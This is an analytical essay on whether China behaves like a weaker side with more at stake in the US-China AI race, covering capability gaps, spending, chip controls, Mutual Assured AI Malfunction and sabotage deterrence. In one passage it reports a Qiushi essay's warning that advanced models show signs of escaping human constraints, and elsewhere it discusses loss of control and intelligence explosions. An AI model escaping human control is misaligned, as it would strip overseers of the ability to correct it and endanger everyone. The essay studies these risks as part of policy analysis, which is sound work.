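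But the rival may slow down much less than the leader does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal AI companies moving from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that outperform top human experts in every field. In an illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

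The leader could also try to lower the laggard's stake by promising it a share of the benefits. In the worked example, halving the laggard's W removed the outcome in which only the laggard raced. Tan likewise finds that giving the loser a large enough share stops competitors from deploying when the expected result is negative. But as in a crisis between states, the leader's growing strength could make its promise hard to believe.

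Another way to make racing less attractive to the laggard is to show it evidence that a loss of control is more likely or more harmful than it thought. Techniques that make a dangerous system somewhat safer could encourage racing, as in the calculation where the laggard began to gamble once the risk fell to 3%.

The laggard also needs to see that the leader has slowed down, or it has no reason to respond. Inspections could show this, but they might also reveal that the leader's lead is small, which would encourage the laggard to try to overtake it.

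## Does China fit the pattern?

China trails the United States in AI by several months and spends much less on it, even relative to the size of its economy. Its leaders treat dependence on foreign technology as a danger to the country, but Americans also describe the AI race as a matter of survival, so it isn't clear that China has more at stake. China fits the pattern better in a long competition over who uses AI best than in a race to build AGI first.

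### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to nine months or more, partly because some compare test scores and others measure time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost completely closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the figure as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

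The gap looks larger when measured in time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

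In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that China had drawn level with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the model as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

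The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but Moonshot had left out cybersecurity and most advanced mathematics. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored about 155.5, roughly level with American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

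The gap of about five months is backward-looking, meaning that it measures how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level. In a race, the forward-looking gap matters more, which is how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. The best American model on the index was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, with an estimated score of 161. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai would each match it in the last days of December 2026, between eight and nine months after its release.

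A gap of a few percent in scores can correspond to a gap of many months. Kimi K3 scored only 3.4% below Mythos Preview, but the Chinese labs still needed most of a year to make up the difference. The percentage means little because the index has no natural zero.

Even the forward-looking estimate is probably too low. It assumed that Chinese labs would keep up their recent pace, and Z.ai has since fallen behind schedule. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Public tests also don't cover models that American companies have built but not released.

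China is therefore behind, but it isn't weak in the way North Vietnam or Iceland was. The Next Web, citing the Stanford survey, reports that China files about 70% of the world's AI patents and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. China would be the stronger side by Arreguín-Toft's measure of power, which is population multiplied by armed forces.

### Does China have more at stake?

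Chinese leaders often say that a backward country gets beaten, a lesson they draw from the defeats that began with the Opium Wars. Xi Jinping said in 2016 that China's greatest hidden danger was that other people controlled core technologies. In 2018 he told the country's leading scientists that China could not get such technologies by asking, buying or begging.

These statements suggest that China has a large stake, but mainly in not depending on foreigners. It could become self-reliant and still reach AGI a year after the United States. Showing that China has an unusually large stake in the AI race would require evidence that its leaders think finishing second would be disastrous, and they rarely say so in public.

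Some in the United States have described the race to AGI as a matter of survival. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

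Both sides have reasons to exaggerate their stakes, because a side gains in a contest of endurance by seeming to care more than it does. Companies also gain if their government thinks it is in a race. OpenAI, for example, argued that some restrictions on its use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed its survival depended on winning.

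It may be better to ask what each country would gain by winning rather than losing. Both sides most fear that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control over everyone else. If having this advantage is worth 100 to either country and being at the other's mercy is worth zero, each has 100 at stake. China may be less satisfied than the United States with the world as it is, but this doesn't affect its stake, because neither outcome would preserve that world.

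In the wars Mack studied, the stronger side could lose and still survive. In the AI race, losing would threaten the survival of either China or the United States if the winner gained control over the other country, but not if it gained only a larger share of a growing market.

China could still have more to lose if an American victory would be harsher than a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner's plan gives Chinese leaders some reason to think so. According to Rendall and colleagues, he seemed to assume that the United States would either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. But many Americans fear that a Chinese victory would spread dictatorship around the world. Showing that the stakes are unequal requires evidence that one of these fears is much better founded, or at least much more strongly felt, than the other.

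Some recent Chinese statements about survival concern AI itself. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could threaten human survival. As in the worked example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, such a fear makes a state less willing to race even if it wants to win just as much.

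One essay doesn't establish what China's leadership believes, and American officials worry about the risk too. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes concern in both countries. But some Chinese references to AI and survival express worry about that risk, and it would be a mistake to count them as evidence of a high stake in winning.

### Is China trying harder?

China spends less on AI than the United States by every common measure, though the size of the gap varies widely between measures. In the Stanford survey, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That is about 0.9% of US GDP (about $31 trillion) and about 0.06% of Chinese GDP (about $19.5 trillion).

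This comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out most Chinese government spending, as well as what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. Figures for capital spending, on things like data centres and chips, include more of this money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together had about $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, mostly because of AI. Bank of America forecast that China's capital spending on AI would be $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with more than half coming from the government.

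Computing capacity gives a similar picture. When Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed the world's large AI computing clusters in early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the capacity they found and China about 15%. They estimated that they had found only 10% to 20% of the world total, and China has more reason to hide its clusters.

| Measure | United States | China | American lead | American lead relative to GDP |
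|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 times | 15 times |
| Capital spending, 2025 | about $400 billion | $84–98 billion | 4 to 5 times | about 3 times |
| Share of known AI computing, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 times | about 3 times |

The gap seemed unlikely to close in 2026. At the start of the year, the four American companies together planned to spend about $650 billion, or about 2% of American GDP. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's biggest spenders, reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion.

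In the simple lottery contest, each side spends in proportion to its stake. If that held here, the capital spending figures would mean that China has only a quarter or a fifth as much at stake as the United States. But companies do most of the spending in the United States, and their aim is profit rather than the country's survival. The figures therefore depend on how easily companies in each country can raise money, as well as on how much anyone wants to win.

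Chinese companies also seem to get more for their money, since they spend much less and remain only months behind. This is partly because following is easier than leading. One reason, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention, is that a laggard can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. The advantage of following ends once the laggard has caught up.

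Some Chinese companies do say they are aiming for superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Amazon's capital spending was about $130 billion in 2025 alone.

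The Chinese state has emphasized other goals. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. Its targets are for the newest AI devices and agents to be in more than 70% of their possible uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it doesn't set a date for AGI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also contrasts American attempts at AGI with China's interest in practical uses.

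Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that there is no race to AGI yet. Governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still move between countries, and companies publish the weights of many leading models, so anyone can download and run them. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment shows it racing to AGI. This is reasonable evidence about policy in 2025, though public sources might not reveal a secret programme. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

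### Can China turn will into means?

China is mainly short of chips rather than money. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies adapted by stockpiling chips, using domestic ones and writing more efficient software. DW (2026) reports that the restrictions also led them to focus on open models built on "good enough" technology.

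Many also rented American chips in other countries, which the rules on exports to China did not prevent. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 imposes licence requirements meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

Moonshot is especially exposed. It rents the computing power it uses to train its models and prefers overseas suppliers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). It normally releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects a release to take a year or longer if it loses its overseas access completely. Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

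This delay could leave Moonshot further behind the frontier on average. Suppose each Kimi model is five months behind when it comes out. If Moonshot releases a new model every six months, it falls to 11 months behind just before each release and averages eight. If it releases one only once a year, it falls to 17 months behind and averages 11. China's overall gap would grow by less, because other Chinese labs release models in between.

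American companies have also made distillation harder. Z.ai has delayed its new flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two measures as a sudden threat to methods that Chinese AI companies have long relied on.

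But these are forecasts from the first weeks of a new rule, and earlier restrictions didn't stop China from narrowing the gap. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. Z.ai released a smaller model in November and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. So the limit on computing power slows Chinese labs, but how much depends on how quickly they find substitutes.

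If the limit holds, a higher stake will help mainly by giving the government a reason to pay for new chip factories, which take years to build.

### What does low effort show?

China's lower spending could mean that its leaders don't think the outcome matters very much. It could also mean that they care a great deal but can't get enough chips, or that they think the Americans are too far ahead to be worth chasing. In the first case, relaxing the chip controls would have little effect on the race. In the second, relaxing them would make Chinese spending surge. In the third, Chinese effort should rise when the gap narrows and fall when it widens.

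The limit on chips clearly matters to the companies, since Moonshot wouldn't rely on foreign data centres if it could easily get all the computing power it wanted at home. Discouragement is a less convincing explanation of what has happened so far, because dozens of Chinese companies kept building new models while well behind. If the new rule widens the gap, discouragement may become more important, as it did for the laggard in Konrad's race.

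A lack of chips explains the government's behaviour less well. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This made it harder for them to train models in the short run, but gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. A government trying to reach AGI as quickly as possible would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could. The decision makes more sense if the government expects the competition to last many years and fears losing access to foreign chips later.

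China therefore may not have a single level of effort. Its leading labs may be trying as hard as their chips allow, while the state pursues a different goal.

### What kind of contest is it?

A country that is behind in a race to AGI can't win the way the Algerian rebels did, who only had to survive until France grew tired of fighting. If the first country to build AGI gains control over the others, it won't matter that the second was willing to keep trying for another twenty years.

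Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a clearly defined end, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage could be such an end, but they doubt that any single step in capability would provide it. A country with very advanced AI might dominate a country with today's models but not one that is only slightly behind.

If this is right, the contest is closer to a tug-of-war, in which one side has to get a certain distance ahead to win. China could then avoid domination by staying close enough to the United States, without overtaking it. This is the nearest equivalent in AI to guerrillas winning by avoiding defeat. A high stake would help China if it made China invest enough to keep up.

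How close China needs to stay to the leading models depends on how fast AI improves. According to scaling01, the length of software task that models can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, doubles about every four months. At this rate, a model five months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 32 times as long. China could therefore stay the same number of months behind for years and then suddenly be too far behind. To avoid this, Chinese labs would need to have built up their computing power before the speed-up began.

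If AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, the countries may compete for decades over who uses it best, and China's prospects in that contest look better. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, scaling01's trend lines never show Chinese models catching up. But on an index from Artificial Analysis, which scaling01 considers a better guide to everyday usefulness, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind, and the trend lines cross in late 2027. Kimi K3 also cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. Xiaomi, an electronics company that entered the field in 2025, accounted for nearly a fifth of model use on OpenRouter within a year.

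A long competition over adoption resembles an endurance contest, because the outcome depends on how long each side can keep paying. A low running cost helps as much as a high stake, and American labs spend much more on computing power than Chinese labs do. But an endurance contest ends when one side quits, and neither the United States or China may have to, since both can profit from AI indefinitely, like two ferry companies that both make money on the same route. So even if China had more at stake, that might not decide the outcome.

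The structure of China's AI industry also suits a long competition better than a sprint. Gul argues that having dozens of capable companies is a strength because China can stay near the frontier even if one or two fail. But each company trains its own models, which spreads a limited supply of chips thinly. In a race to AGI, a government would have good reason to put most of the chips into one or two projects.

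### The case for and against

One argument that China fits the pattern is that its effort looks low only because the United States controls the supply of chips. Chinese labs have searched hard for ways around this limit, and have stayed within months of rivals with several times their computing power. American restrictions may also be raising China's stake by confirming the belief that dependence is dangerous. A poorer state can also catch up by giving one project first claim on its resources, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States.

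That precedent also gives a good reason to doubt that China fits the pattern, because China isn't behaving as the Soviet Union did. It hasn't pooled its scarce chips in a single project, and its companies publish the weights of their best models, so Americans can use them too. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, so the Chinese companies that lead in open models are giving away something valuable. That makes sense if they want to win customers and set standards, but it would be strange if China believed it was racing for its survival.

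The case against is stronger at present, mainly because it is hard to show that China has more at stake than the United States. Even if a lack of chips explained all of the difference in spending, this would show only that China might care more than its spending suggests, not that it cares more than the United States does.

Even if China isn't racing now, that could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold. Early signs would probably include the state moving chips from most of its AI companies to a few, companies no longer releasing their best models' weights, and limits on where leading researchers can travel or work.

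## Could a laggard that cannot catch up stop the leader instead?

A state that cannot win the race to AGI may still be able to stop its rival from winning. It must be able to damage the leader's project and be willing to risk the consequences, but it doesn't have to match the leader's models. A shortage of chips limits what a determined laggard can achieve in the race, but does much less to weaken its threat to damage the leader's project, especially if it has nuclear weapons.

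Fearon explains why in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its conventional strength. North Korea's population is 7% of that of the United States and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

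### Stakes in a confrontation

Trying to stop the leader also changes what each side has at stake. In a race that one side must win, each side will either dominate the other or be at the other's mercy. If the laggard threatens the leader's project, the leader's failure may instead mean that nobody dominates. The leader then stands to lose only its chance of dominance, while the laggard still stands to lose its independence.

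Suppose each side values dominance at 100, a balance of power at 80, being at the other's mercy at 0 and nuclear war at −20. A side's critical risk is the greatest risk of war it will accept rather than give way. The laggard's is (80 − 0)/(80 + 20), or 80%, and the leader's is (100 − 80)/(100 + 20), or about 17%. If both sides know these figures, the leader should give way.

But the leader may not believe that stopping would preserve the balance. If it is sure the laggard would carry on and overtake it, the leader's stake is the full 100 and its critical risk rises to 83%. If it thinks there is an even chance of this, its critical risk is 50%. The laggard's advantage in resolve therefore depends on convincing the leader that a halt would bind both sides. Americans who describe the race as a matter of survival usually assume it would not.

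### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it might use it to invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and one that lost control of it would endanger everybody. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to produce such a system, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

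The responses they foresee begin with espionage and covert sabotage of a model's training. A state that needed to go further could launch open cyberattacks and, finally, physical attacks on data centres. They expect states to do this by default, and they propose ways to make it less dangerous. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), these include better communication, inspections, and building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians.

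MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but it relies on prevention instead of retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In that case the stronger state attacked the weaker one's project, so a laggard acting against the leader would be in an unusual position.

A threat of sabotage could give states a reason to hold back that is missing from Tan's model of the AGI race. In that model, a worse catastrophe doesn't make either side more cautious, because a state that holds back may still suffer a disaster caused by its rival. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps a state safe and the threat of worse retaliation discourages a first strike. Suppose a first strike costs 10 to launch and has an even chance of disarming the enemy. The attacker would need a prize worth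 120 if retaliation would cost it 100, and 220 if it would cost 200. In the AGI race, if sabotage fell only on states that raced, holding back would at least spare a state from attack.

The penalty may be too mild, however. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers an attack. If so, it might as well race and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the leader, by forcing it to spend money on protection, and steer it away from the most dangerous methods. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that no state would dare to race.

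### Knowing when to act

A laggard can count its rival's data centres more easily than it can judge the rival's progress. AI Frontiers points out that better algorithms can matter as much as more chips, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Frontier research in the United States is also spread across at least a dozen laboratories. Lax security at many of them helps foreign spies track progress, but it could also help a laggard steal the technology, so the leader may not tolerate that access.

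False alarms are a serious problem even for a good intelligence service. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage. The service detects 90% of real breakthroughs, but it also raises an alarm 20% of the time when there is no breakthrough. Only 19% of its alarms would be correct. In the earlier example, a laggard certain of the danger would accept an 80% risk of war to remove it. After one of these alarms, it would accept only about a 15% risk, even if it was sure that an attack would work.

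Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes mistaken attacks more likely whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. That is a fair defence of the proposal, but they also concede that the danger is real. In her essay in the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the period in which each side has to guess how close the other is.

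It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test exactly how destructive it would have to be.

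But while both sides can recognize a destructive cyberattack, the automation of research may happen gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that coding agents have arguably begun this automation already. The critic David Abecassis worries that once recursion begins, it could take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

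### Could an attack work?

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the leader's project is much more fragile. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

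Both could be right, because delaying a project is much easier than destroying an industry. A delay might be enough for a laggard that is catching up, but one that is falling further behind would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk escalation.

Karl Mueller (not the Mueller who studied Vietnam) points out in the RAND volume that small, deniable attacks are the hardest to deter, though they may also do less damage. Retaliation in kind may not deter a laggard either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to cripple its rival's more advanced one. The leader would have to threaten something the laggard valued more, which would increase the risk of a wider war.

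### Now or later?

A laggard that fears the leader's future power may prefer to act while it still can. Japan attacked the much stronger United States in 1941, and Karl Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race could plausibly feel a similar desperation.

Suppose the laggard sees a 20% chance that the leader will gain power over it, and any attack carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. If it waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real and can avoid attacking if it isn't. With the same values as before, never attacking is worth 64 to it. The table compares its other choices.

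| Chance an attack would work now | Chance in a year | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70 | 78 |
| 100% | 25% | 70 | 67 |
| 25% | 25% | 59 | 67 |

The laggard attacks at once only in the second case, when the leader's project is vulnerable now but soon won't be. This matters to the disagreement over whether the leader should protect its data centres. MAIM's supporters warn that heavy protection could look as if the leader is preparing to seek dominance. Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient.

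In the example, the leader's defences discourage an early attack once they are finished but encourage one while they are unfinished. The leader would therefore do best to finish them before the laggard becomes seriously worried. If the laggard saw only a 5% chance of domination, it would wait in all three cases.

The leader could also promise not to use its power, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise would be hard to believe. A leader with aggressive plans would make the same promise and break it later, since the gains from dominance could be far larger than any penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose power to people with other intentions.

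Patell and Guest add that partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival may doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would abuse it. The 20% in the example could be the product of an 80% chance that such superiority is possible, a 50% chance that the leader achieves it if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the leader then uses it against the laggard. If reassurance cut the last figure to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 12%, and the laggard would wait even in the second case.

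The laggard's nuclear arsenal is another reason for it to wait. Fearon doubts that AGI could make a nuclear power defenceless. To disarm one, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and could not test the attack under real conditions. The laggard could also add decoys, or find ways to deliver warheads that missile defences can't stop. The weapons that let the laggard threaten the leader's project would therefore still protect the laggard if the project succeeded, so it has less to gain by risking war now.

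But the decision depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential, and notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it because doing so attracts investment.

Commitment problems make early action more tempting, but restraint still seems more likely than a major attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but think this could change if an intelligence explosion were evident. Espionage and minor sabotage are much more likely, because they cost little and a state can deny them.

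Karl Mueller suggests that rather than stop the Americans, China might let them reach AGI first, copy what they did and try to put it to better use. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

A nuclear state with a weak AI industry has less to gain from following the leader. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that Vladimir Putin, who is unlikely to get superintelligent AI first, would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on power. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. Russia may therefore be a better example than China of a weaker side with more at stake, though in a confrontation rather than in the AI race.

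### Would a share of the gains help?

A guaranteed share of the gains would lower the laggard's stake in a confrontation, as it does in the race. Suppose the share raises the value of losing from 0 to 40. The laggard's stake in stopping the project then falls from 80 to 40, and its critical risk falls from 80% to 40%. If the laggard thinks the leader is as likely to break the promise as to keep it, its critical risk falls only to 60%.

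A state worried about its survival gains little from a promised share of future income if the leader could cancel it once dominant. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, suggests offering early access to the commercial benefits of AI to countries that meet safety standards. He also suggests making their supply of advanced chips conditional on inspections, perhaps with remote off-switches. These measures would give a laggard good reasons to cooperate, but the leader could still break its promises because it would control the switch.

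A share would be more reassuring if it left the laggard with something the leader couldn't take back, such as enough computing power of its own to stay close behind. But that computing power would also help the laggard race or attack. Patell and Guest consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten other states' survival. Some of the mechanisms they discuss depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

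American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss the risks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The incident channel could help prevent an attack based on a false alarm. But a laggard deciding whether to wait would also want to know what the leader will do once it is far ahead, and the laggard can learn very little about that from general support for guardrails.
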